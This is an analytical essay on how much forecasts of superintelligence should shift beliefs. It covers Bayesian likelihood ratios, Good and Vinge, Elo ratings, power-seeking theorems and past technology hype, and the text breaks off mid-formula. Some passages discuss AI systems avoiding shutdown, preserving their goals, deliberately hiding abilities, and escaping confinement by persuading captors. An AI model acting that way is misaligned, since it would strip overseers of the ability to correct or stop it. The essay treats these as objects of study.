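# Predicting the consequences of superintelligence: whether such forecasts carry information

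## What a forecast of superintelligence says, and when it carries information

Superintelligence is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that far exceeds the most capable humans at nearly every cognitive task. No such system exists, but mathematicians, computer scientists and novelists have been predicting one for decades, and many have also predicted that it would change human life more than any earlier invention. Leading AI developers now make the same prediction about their own technology. In August 2026, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026), some of them said that their technology had reached the "singularity", the moment when machines begin to speed up their own development.

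The speakers may have seen something in the technology that justifies their prediction. Or they may be talking the way people talk about any invention that impresses them, and would say much the same whether or not the prediction came true. To tell which, a listener has to know exactly what they predict and how likely they would be to say it if they were wrong.

### Good's argument and Vinge's dates

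The computing pioneer Alan Turing wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would probably not take long to outstrip human powers (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas). Most later writers repeat the version by Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He added that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

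The argument gives a reason to think that the machine could improve on itself, but no reason to think that each improvement would be as large or as quick as the one before. Good also forecast that an ultraintelligent machine was "more probable than not" within the twentieth century and that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way", according to passages from the paper collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

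Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, took up the argument a generation later. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) described several routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers, networks, close links between people and computers, and biology. It called the result the Singularity, a point beyond which existing models of the future would fail. Vinge expected it within thirty years, mainly because computer hardware had improved so steadily. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years. Since "thirty years from now" means a later date each time someone repeats it, Vinge gave specific years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

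He also described what people would see if the Singularity were not coming, which few forecasts of this kind do. One possibility was that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which would put the hardware of 1992 as much as ten orders of magnitude short of a brain. In that case, he wrote, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because designers could not automate their increasingly complex work.

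*From AGI to ASI* (2026) places human-level AI and superintelligence on one continuous scale with no exact threshold between them, so two honest judges could disagree about the year in which a forecast came true. An intelligence explosion, in current usage, is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) specifies the speed, with years of advances compressed into months or less. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) had defined the term more by its outcome, which is systems whose capabilities far surpass those of humanity as a whole. If AI-driven progress reached that speed but stopped before producing such systems, it would meet the newer definition but not the older one.

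Transformative AI, by contrast, is defined by its effects. The term means AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) traces this definition to the philanthropy researcher Holden Karnofsky in 2016. A very large number of merely competent systems might meet it, but a superintelligence that its developers never used would not.

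### Four claims in one forecast

Good's forecast contains at least four claims: that a certain capability will exist, that it will exist by 2000, that it will then grow explosively, and that society will be unrecognisable afterwards. People usually state and argue about such claims together, but each needs its own evidence.

Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it, from when it is used in widespread products and when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or national security. A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may therefore both be right. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development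 into years or months. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare urgently for an intelligence explosion, but are more cautious about predicting its effects. They write that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, since experiments take time, specialised materials need supply chains, and regulators have their own procedures. Testing how well an AI system writes code would not show how much these constraints would slow progress.

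How fast AI would improve is also a separate question, and mathematics helps to describe this gap in Good's argument. Chan and colleagues model what happens once AI systems do all AI research, using a quantity *r*, the returns to research effort. Better AI amounts to a larger and faster research workforce, while the remaining discoveries get harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the growing difficulty outweighs the added effort and progress dies away. If *r* is exactly 1, the two effects cancel out and progress continues at a steady rate. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI, and calculate that at such values, with no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. They acknowledge that the data behind the estimates are thin, and the assumption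 of no other bottleneck is a large one. Good's machine could therefore exist and design its successors, and progress could still die away. Acceleration can also take more than one form. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never approaches a vertical asymptote, which means it doesn't become infinite by a finite date.

In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) finds the same bundling in the current debate. He divides the superintelligence view into three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after. He observes that each prediction combines a claim about direction with a claim about speed and scale, and that the best sceptical arguments challenge only the claim about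 speed and scale. This leaves room for considerable agreement between the superintelligence view and its main rival, the normal technology view, which holds that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

Bundling also makes forecasts look more probable than they are. Suppose someone gives each of Good's four claims a 70% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The chance that all four are true is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

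### How far a forecast should move a probability

Bayes' rule states how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Its simplest form uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

```
posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio
```

The prior odds of a claim are its odds before the evidence, and the posterior odds are its odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

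Suppose, to use illustrative numbers, that a listener starts with a prior of 1% (odds of 1 to 99) that AI will soon bring unprecedented change. The listener then hears prominent people in the industry announce a new era of history. If such a change were coming, the probability of hearing this would be high, say 0.95. But impressive technologies attract such talk anyway, so the probability without the change is perhaps 0.90. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, and the listener's probability rises from 1% to about 1.05%.

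Suppose the listener instead hears a specific forecast, one that names a milestone, a date and the reasons for expecting both. Let the probability of hearing it be 0.60 if the change is coming and 0.05 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is 12, so the odds become 12 to 99 and the probability of the change rises to about 10.8%. Even if the change is coming, the listener is less likely to hear this forecast than the excited talk. But the forecast raises the probability much more, because the listener would rarely hear it if the change were not coming.

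The result depends on that 0.05, and precise wording alone does not justify the figure. Someone who predicts every spring that the human era will end in a particular month is being specific but uninformative. A forecast is uninformative if the speaker would make it with the same probability whatever was going to happen. Its likelihood ratio is then 1, so it leaves the odds unchanged. The same reasoning applies to the signs that Vinge told his readers to watch for. He expected automation to reach higher and higher-level jobs and radical ideas to spread ever faster, but an ordinary, successful wave of computing would produce both even if superintelligence were not coming. If hardware progress had levelled off, that would have distinguished the two cases better.

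The absence of excited talk is also evidence, and might be stronger evidence than its presence. If such talk has a probability of 0.95 under one hypothesis and 0.90 under the other, hearing it should barely change the odds. Its absence has probabilities of 0.05 and 0.10, so a listener who heard none would have reason to halve the odds on the first hypothesis.

Two specific forecasts, each with a likelihood ratio of 12, would raise the listener's probability from 1% to about 59%, but only if the forecasters reached their views independently. If one had read the other's essay and agreed, the second forecast would add much less, and possibly nothing.

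The prior matters as much as the evidence. Someone who began at 20% and heard the same specific forecast would end at 75%. A person who began at zero would stay there, since zero multiplied by any ratio is zero. According to Gizmodo, Good, a Bayesian who didn't believe in God, avoided this problem by giving God's existence a small positive probability, so that evidence could change his mind.

### The speaker, the argument and the outcome

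The calculation so far considers only how probable it was that the speaker would make the forecast. A listener can also assess the speaker's argument and, eventually, compare the forecast with what happens.

Take the head of an AI company who would announce an intelligence explosion in any case, because the company needs investors. The announcement has a likelihood ratio near 1. The argument that comes with it may still be sound. Facts about the world produce evidence, evidence persuades experts, and experts make statements. A listener who hears only the statement has to reason backwards along this chain and needs to know how reliable the expert is. A listener who can examine the evidence directly no longer needs the expert's opinion as a clue to it. In probability notation,

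```
P(claim | argument, speaker) = P(claim | argument)
```

and probability theorists say that the argument "screens off" the speaker. Whether Good was a sober man or an excitable one has no bearing on whether designing machines is an intellectual activity.

The equation holds only for a listener who can follow the whole argument and knows of everything that counts against it. Listeners to arguments about AI often don't meet those conditions. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, published an assessment commissioned by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80% of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's benchmark scores to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, and that Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders cannot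 check that argument, so they have to rely on their trust in METR and Anthropic. Selection is also a problem, because a speaker with a fixed conclusion will look for arguments that favour it. That he found one is therefore little evidence for the conclusion, though the argument itself may be good.

Outcomes are the hardest evidence to dispute, but they take the longest to arrive. Good thought it "more probable than not" that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. That didn't happen, which counts against his timing, but not decisively, since his wording allows for being wrong nearly half the time. The missed date has almost no bearing on his claim that such a machine would set off an intelligence explosion, because nobody has built one yet. Vinge's thirty years ran out in 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

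The final outcome of a forecast about a single enormous event comes too late to help anyone prepare, so intermediate claims matter more. Salvaggio quotes one from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote in November 2026 that AI as good as the best humans at AI research was "a couple of months away", and that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030 or sooner. The first claim can be checked years before the 2030 deadline for the second. If it proves wrong, his reasons for the second will look weaker, but even if it proves right, that won't show that AI can go on to match experts in every other field.

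### Forecasts that nothing unusual will happen

None of this favours the sceptic. "Nothing unusual will happen" is also something that a person can say whatever the evidence.

Suppose a serious flood hits a town on one day in 10,000. A warden who reports every evening that there will be no flood tomorrow is right 99.99% of the time, but nobody learns anything from him. A second warden raises the alarm on ten evenings out of the 10,000, and the flood follows one of them. She has made nine mistakes to his one, so counting errors would wrongly rank him above her. Her alarm sounded before the only flood and before fewer than one in a thousand ordinary days, which gives it a likelihood ratio above 1,000, though with a single flood on record she may have been lucky.

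The calculation in the worked example also applies to dismissals. If commentators dismiss the latest technology with probability 0.95 when no great change is coming and 0.90 when one is, a dismissal lowers the listener's probability of a great change from 1% to about 0.95%.

A sceptical consensus can also lead a listener to count the same reason more than once. Williams describes a default scepticism that rests on the rarity of extraordinary events. That rarity is a good reason for a low prior, but the listener's prior of 1% already reflects it. Suppose three commentators dismiss the forecast, all because such things rarely happen, and the listener treats each dismissal as independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of one third. Counting the same reason three more times lowers the probability from 1% to about 0.04%, although nobody has examined anything about AI.

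A sceptic can make a stronger case by citing evidence that could have turned out differently. Salvaggio challenges Patel's forecast with an experiment from the summer of 2026, in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers but withheld the papers. The scientists who had written the papers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but persisted with approaches that had plainly failed. That result is less likely if AI is about to match the best human researchers than if it is not, so it lowers the odds on Patel's first claim. How far it lowers them depends on how much the agents resemble the systems Patel has in mind. Salvaggio anticipates the reply that nobody attributed recursive self-improvement to existing models. The reply has some force, because the faster the models are changing, the closer the likelihood ratio of the agents'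 failure comes to 1.

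## What can be predicted about a mind more capable than its predictors

Vinge's claim that existing models would fail at the Singularity seems to undermine the rest of his forecast. He reported that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". They had once placed the unknowable part of history millions of years ahead, but their most careful extrapolations now placed it in the near future. Vinge himself could describe the first month or two after the event only by analogy to the rise of humankind.

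Taken literally, the claim that no model works beyond the wall rules out every forecast, even the forecast that life there will be unrecognisable. But Vinge did make predictions, including that people would fail to confine a superhuman machine. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. Over years of their own time, he argued, the prisoners would surely think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Vinge predicted the escape without saying what the advice would be.

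A weaker chess player cannot predict every move of a stronger one, because anyone who could would be able to play those moves and would then be just as strong. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, apply this argument to the chess program Stockfish 17 in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as a formal impossibility result. The chess argument does not rule out predicting some of the moves or the winner. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen, and can predict who will win.

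### Predicting the win without the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky explained how someone can expect a stronger player to win without being able to predict that player's moves. He wrote that he was too weak a chess player to distinguish the former world champion Garry Kasparov from a lesser grandmaster by their moves. In any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find. His belief that Kasparov was stronger therefore didn't change which moves he expected, but it led him to give more probability to final positions in which Kasparov had won. A draw or a defeat would have counted against the belief.

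Chess players put numbers on such expectations with the rating system of the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, and a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½, the stronger player's expected score in a game is

```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))
```

Under the Elo rating system, two equally rated chess players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. A lead of 200 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, a lead of 400 to 0.91, and a lead of 800 to about 0.99. With an 800-point lead, the stronger player should drop about one point in a hundred games, perhaps through two draws. An observer who knows both ratings still can't predict which of the twenty legal first moves White will choose.

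Under the formula, a still greater advantage would add little. A lead of 2,000 points gives 0.99999. Someone already almost certain to lose learns very little more about the result from hearing that the opponent is even stronger.

Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident that they will arrive. He would be just as confident if the friend lived in another district and took an entirely different route.

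In the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a reader objected that a fair coin is also unpredictable on each toss, yet about half of many tosses will be heads, and nobody thinks the coin is intelligent. But an observer can predict the coin's result just by counting sequences, because nearly all long sequences of heads and tails contain about half heads. Very few sequences of left and right turns end at the airport, so predicting that the car will arrive there requires knowledge of the driver.

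Surprising moves are not in themselves a sign of skill. In *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), Yudkowsky compares Kasparov with a machine that picks each move at random, using the probabilities an observer would give to Kasparov's moves. The observer is equally unsure what either player will do next, but should expect the machine to lose because it will sometimes play the bad moves that the observer wrongly thought Kasparov might make.

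### Where the inference fails

Yudkowsky had to know that his friend wanted him to catch the flight, knew the city and could plan a route. To predict what a superintelligence would achieve, an observer would similarly need to know its goal. The result must also depend on skill, and the system must have the means to act.

Roulette does not meet the condition about skill. A European wheel has 37 pockets, 18 of them red, so a bet on red wins 48.6% of the time and loses 2.7% of the stake on average. A superintelligence would do no better than a child if the wheel is fair and both can only bet. A player who could measure the ball's speed might do better, and one who wanted money could earn it outside the casino. The forecast of a loss therefore depends on rules that limit the player to guessing.

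An adult who has learned noughts and crosses can draw every game against a superintelligence, because a player who makes no mistakes cannot lose. A program that always beat beginners would be rated far above them, but that lead would not help predict its results against the adult. Ratings summarise past games, and they predict results against new opponents only where better play is still possible. There are also no games from which to estimate a superintelligence's rating.

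What a mind can achieve also depends on its resources. The best chess player in the world, left with only a king, will lose to a competent amateur who has a king and a queen.

Knowing the goal may be the hardest condition to satisfy. Suppose a chess player rated 800 points above the opponent might be trying to lose, perhaps to encourage a child. If an observer thinks the player is equally likely to be trying to win or to lose, and could do either equally reliably, the player's expected score is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.5. The player's strength hasn't changed, but the observer can no longer predict who will win, only that a draw is unlikely.

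People disagree about whether the world at large is more like chess or more like roulette. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) discusses the argument that intelligence soon stops helping because errors grow as a forecast reaches further ahead. In weather forecasting, small errors in the initial measurements eventually make the forecast useless. The paper also cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who considered long-range political forecasting impossible. They asked how anyone could say what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. The paper accepts that such limits exist but finds no reason to think that humans are close to them. In Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, the best participants were more accurate about events 300 days away than the others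 were about events 100 days away.

Reaching a goal can take less foresight than predicting the future. Someone driving to the airport doesn't need to know beforehand which road will be closed if he can find another when he reaches the barrier. A superintelligence that could act, observe the result and try again might succeed in a world it could not predict far ahead. Trial and error would help it less where each result takes ten years to arrive, or where the first mistake is final.

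### Goals that would serve almost any other goal

Some researchers have tried to predict how a superintelligence would behave without knowing its goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that agents with very different final goals would adopt many of the same intermediate ones, a thesis called instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources. A machine whose goal is to prove a theorem and one whose goal is to make paperclips could both use more computers, and neither is likely to achieve its goal if someone switches it off.

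Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of this claim in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They studied Markov decision processes, models of an environment with a finite number of states. Each action leads to a new state with fixed probabilities. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy chooses the actions that collect the most reward.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines the power of a state, roughly, as the reward an optimal agent could collect after reaching it, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state from which the agent can settle permanently in either of two places has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

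According to the main theorems, keeping options open is optimal for most reward functions in environments with certain symmetries. In a small example, an agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future. It can shut down permanently, or carry on and settle in state A or state B. The three final states have rewards of 1, 2 and 3 in some order. Shutdown has the highest reward in two of the six possible orders, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other four. With *n* places to settle instead of two, avoiding shutdown is optimal in a fraction *n*/(*n* + 1) of the possible orders.

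The general proof works by swapping rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for A produces one that makes carrying on the best choice. Each reward function that favours shutdown therefore has a partner that favours carrying on. The first kind cannot outnumber the second, so avoiding shutdown is optimal for at least half of the arrangements. The sequel, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), raises the guarantee to three quarters in a toy environment. It also suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal for the video game character Pac-Man to die immediately.

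These results depend on the strong assumptions that the agent observes its environment completely and behaves optimally. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise but have not proved it. "Most" means most of the possible ways of rearranging the rewards, counted equally, although real developers try to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour. In one of the paper's environments, seeking power is a detour for most reward functions. The paper also leaves open when an agent that seeks power would take it from anyone else. Turner has since written on his website, TurnTrout, that he considers the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend.

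### Gallow's objection

J. Dmitri Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. A machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and gather resources on the way.

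Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would do if its desires were random. He assumes that the random draw favours no possible course of events over another, that high and low values are equally likely, and that the value of one course of events carries no information about the value of another. If the agent makes a single decision between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either. If there are *n* acts, it has at least a 1/2^(*n*−1) chance of choosing any given one, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The agent may care about the acts themselves as well as their results. If it wants to calculate digits of pi, for example, it might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to seize resources.

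Even so, Gallow finds three biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. To see why the second bias arises, suppose that the agent can either keep its desires and choose between *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make it choose *a*. It compares one possible future, in which its desires change, with the better of two futures in which they don't. If the values of all three come from the same distribution, the agent will keep its desires two times out of three.

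The bias towards having more choices agrees with what Turner and colleagues found, but Gallow denies that it amounts to a bias towards survival or power. He describes a game in which an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Playing opens up more choices, so an agent with random desires is, other things being equal, more likely to play than to take the safe option. The bias against chance may also discourage plans to seek power, since their results are hard to predict. When commenters asked about such plans, Gallow replied that he had no idea which bias would be stronger.

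He adds that one outcome can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. People who have to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either.

The replies concede limits to what can be predicted. *The Veto Variable* (2026) claims to derive the direction of an agent's incentive without assuming any probability distribution over goals, but admits that a direction without a magnitude is "an incentive, not a prediction". *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts that it predicts much, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The paper considers the thesis more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would include the superintelligences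 that worry Bostrom if they had the means to gain it. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, which disputes even the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow confirmed.

Turner's theorems count all rearrangements of the rewards equally, and Gallow draws desires at random, but real training makes some goals much more likely than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) therefore extends Gallow's point, arguing that a forecast of power-seeking may need assumptions about how the particular system works. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about resistance to shutdown, and adds that the experimental case for a catastrophic problem needs substantially more evidence. According to *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), the philosophical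 criticisms "change the empirical burden" but do not remove the safety concern. Although the mathematics can't replace tests of whether AI systems avoid shutdown, it gives a reason to run them.

### What the superintelligence view rules out

Because a cleverer mind is unpredictable, someone who believes an AI system is a dangerous superintelligence can also fit any observation to that belief. If the system obeys its operators, it may be waiting for an opportunity. If it fails a test, it may be hiding its abilities, and if it openly resists, it is plainly hostile.

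The three observations can't all be evidence for the same claim. Suppose, for simplicity, that exactly one of them must occur. Their probabilities then add up to 1 whether or not the claim is true. If open resistance is more probable when the claim is true, then at least one of obedience and failure must be less probable, and observing that one should lower the odds of the claim. Someone who thinks each observation is equally probable whether or not the claim is true can't treat any of them as evidence for or against it.

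The claim that a very capable system will reach its destination can become empty in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares write that smarter AI systems are easier to predict in one respect, because they will reach "whatever destination they were steering toward". This rules something out only if the observer names the destination beforehand. If the friend who promised to drive to the airport stops at a lake, the forecast was wrong. If the observer can decide afterward that the friend must have wanted to go to the lake, any destination would fit the forecast.

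Yudkowsky and Soares also make a forecast that avoids this problem, because it only rules out an outcome. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, they imagine someone predicting that in two hundred years exactly eight whales will exist, all of them purple. People could invent hundreds of stories that end this way, but that wouldn't be evidence for the prediction. An outcome that specific won't happen unless something powerful is trying to bring it about. Yudkowsky and Soares think the same is true of a good future with superintelligence, because current methods give developers very little control over what an AI system steers towards, and most of the possible outcomes are bad for people.

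The forecast of disaster would be wrong if people used current methods to build a superintelligence and then flourished alongside it for generations. But the argument depends heavily on the premise about current methods, because a specific outcome is not always hard to reach. Grammatical English makes up only a tiny fraction of all possible strings of letters, yet trained language models produce it reliably. Researchers can study how well developers control the goals of existing systems long before anyone learns whether the forecast was right.

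Other claims about superintelligence rule something out too, once the forecaster has specified them well enough:

- If a system is superintelligent, experts with the same information and time should not keep beating it at a wide range of tasks where better performance is possible. Losses at roulette and draws at noughts and crosses don't count.
- If a system is good at steering towards a stated goal, it should still reach the goal when testers change the starting point or put obstacles in the way. A driver who gets lost whenever a road is closed has only memorised a route.
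- If avoiding shutdown is useful for most goals, then capable agents with a wide variety of goals should not accept shutdown as often as they avoid it when avoiding it is cheap. A forecast that they will nearly always avoid it needs evidence about the strength of the incentive, which the theorems do not supply.
- If people cannot confine a superintelligence, as Vinge argued, none should remain confined for decades while it wants to leave and can talk to people outside.
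- If AI research by AI systems leads to an intelligence explosion, such systems should not do all of the research for years while progress stays at its old pace.
- If superintelligence transforms the world soon after it arrives, there should not be a decade in which businesses and governments use it freely and economic growth stays at its usual rate.

If a forecaster has to say beforehand how likely a superintelligence is to lose a contest on purpose, a loss remains informative, even though the forecaster can still explain it as deliberate. Suppose a superintelligence would win with probability 0.9 and lose deliberately with probability 0.1, while an ordinary system would lose with probability 0.9. The likelihood ratio for a loss is then 0.1/0.9, so a loss divides the odds that the system is a superintelligence by nine.

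## Predictions of total change that accompanied earlier technologies

A forecast of total change is weaker evidence the more often people make such forecasts about technologies that turn out to change much less. Some of these forecasts are older than computing. At the start of the twentieth century, the American historian Henry Adams noticed that coal output kept doubling and inferred a "Law of Acceleration" for technology in general, which he later extended to human thought. As Fisher and Severini recount in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Adams expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest, but this did not happen.

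### The telegraph, the aeroplane, nuclear power and the internet

Engineers finished the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic in August 1858. In *The Story of the Telegraph*, published that year, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that old prejudices and hostilities could not survive now that nations had such an instrument for exchanging thoughts. President James Buchanan, replying to a message from Queen Victoria, hoped the cable would be a bond of perpetual peace between their countries.

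The cable failed within weeks, and a lasting one did not follow until 1866. After that, news that had taken about ten days to cross the ocean by ship arrived in minutes, which changed trade and journalism a great deal. But hostilities did not end. In July 1870 Otto von Bismarck, the Prussian chief minister, shortened a telegram about a diplomatic meeting so that it read like an insult and released it to the press. France declared war within a week. Britain and the United States have not fought each other since 1858, which was Buchanan's narrower hope, but they had also been at peace from 1815 to 1858, without a cable.

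The historian Joseph Corn described similar hopes for the aeroplane in *The Winged Gospel* (1983), a study of American enthusiasm for flight between 1900 and 1950. Enthusiasts expected aeroplanes to bring peace and equality, and many thought every family would own one. Orville Wright wrote in 1917 that he and his brother had believed their invention would make further wars practically impossible. Bombers destroyed dozens of cities in the Second World War. In 1933 Eugene Vidal, the federal official in charge of civil aviation, proposed a $700 aeroplane for ordinary households, about the price of a car, but no manufacturer managed to produce one at that price. Sales of small planes jumped just after the war and soon collapsed. Flying became common, but most people fly as airline passengers.

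People who doubted the aeroplane made mistakes too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) quotes a Boeing engineer who said that nobody would ever build a bigger plane than the 247, an airliner that held ten people.

The best-known promise about nuclear power came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who told science writers in September 1954 that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected those children to know of great famines only as history and to live far longer than their parents. Some people in the industry were much less hopeful, including C. G. Suits, General Electric's director of research, who had said a few years earlier that atomic power would be expensive. Historians still argue about whether Strauss meant fission reactors or the fusion reactors that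 his commission was studying in secret.

Nuclear plants now produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and customers pay for it by the unit. It is less clear how much of the shortfall to blame on the technology, and commenters on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog, disagree about it. One calls nuclear energy the classic example of a change that opponents blocked, and another points to the many reactors in operation. Famines did become rarer and lives longer, as Strauss predicted, but mostly because of medicine, sanitation and farming. Scoring his speech outcome by outcome would therefore give him credit for improvements that had little to do with nuclear power.

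The early internet revived hopes that people had once had for the telegraph. In *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* (1996), the writer and activist John Perry Barlow told governments that they had no sovereignty online. A year later Nicholas Negroponte, the director of the MIT Media Lab, predicted that the internet would bring world peace because children who grew up with it would not know what nationalism was. Governments have since learned to censor the internet and spy through it, and nationalists use it as skilfully as anyone else. Predictions from those years that the internet would change little have held up no better. The astronomer Clifford Stoll wrote in 1995 that no online database would replace the daily newspaper. In 1998 the economist Paul Krugman wrote that by 2005 or so it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had.

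All four technologies worked, and three of them spread about as widely as enthusiasts could have hoped. The enthusiasts' main mistake was to infer what people would do with a technology from what it could do. Cheap messages between countries, for example, can help people start quarrels as well as settle them.

### Machines that would do all the work

In March 1964 a committee of more than thirty academics, writers and activists, including the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. It argued that computers, combined with self-regulating machines, would give the economy almost unlimited productive capacity while needing less and less human labour. The committee expected that people could then no longer rely on jobs for income, so it asked for a guaranteed income for everyone. US unemployment instead fell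 from about 5.4% at the time to 3.4% by the end of 1968, partly because of wartime spending. The number of Americans in work has more than doubled since 1964.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that machines would be capable within twenty years of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 they were still far from it. Simon thought that automation would raise wages and leave people employed, without social upheaval, and he called the fear of automation a "bogeyman". His employment forecast was roughly right over those twenty years, but that doesn't vindicate his economics, because the machines that would have tested it had not been built.

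By the early 1980s the excitement had moved to expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of if-then rules drawn from interviews with specialists. The Japanese government began a ten-year project in 1982 to build computers that could reason and converse. Robin Hanson, then a graduate student in Chicago, read what he calls "gushy" press articles about how AI would soon change jobs and the whole economy. He roughly believed them, and in 1984 he left for Silicon Valley to join in, as he recounts in the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Robin Hanson on Predicting the Future of Artificial Intelligence*.

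Some expert systems saved their owners money, but they were expensive to maintain and failed on cases their rules did not cover. The market for the specialised computers that ran many of them collapsed in 1987, and the Japanese project ended in 1992 without reaching its larger aims. Hanson had also gone to California to pursue hypertext publishing, a system of linked documents. He had been as impressionable about hypertext as about artificial intelligence, but about ten years later the World Wide Web took off.

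### Hanson's thirty-year cycle

Hanson later concluded that the boom he had joined was one of a series. In the podcast he says that interest and concern about AI or automation surge roughly every thirty years, and he lists booms in the 1910s, the 1930s, the 1960s, the 1980s and the 2010s. He adds that people in the 1820s similarly feared that the machines of the industrial revolution would take all the jobs. He identifies a boom by investment in firms, students moving into computer science, and a wave of excited and worried articles.

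The dates fit a thirty-year cycle only loosely. Neighbouring booms are twenty or thirty years apart, except for the first two, which are ninety years apart. Armstrong and colleagues propose testing such patterns by asking whether they would have survived if history had gone slightly differently. The worry of the 1930s came during the Depression, and that of the 1960s followed the spread of commercial computers. If either had come ten years later, the spacing would have changed. The list is better evidence that such booms recur than that they recur at regular intervals. Hanson also placed the latest boom near its end or past its peak, but Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, still described a rush to build data centres in June 2026.

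From the series Hanson draws a rough probability. If people have forecast something soon five times and it has not happened, he says, the chance this time is "maybe no more than one in five", which could still be high enough to deserve attention. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a similar answer. After *s* successes in *n* trials, the rule puts the chance of success on the next trial at

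```
(s + 1) / (n + 2)
```

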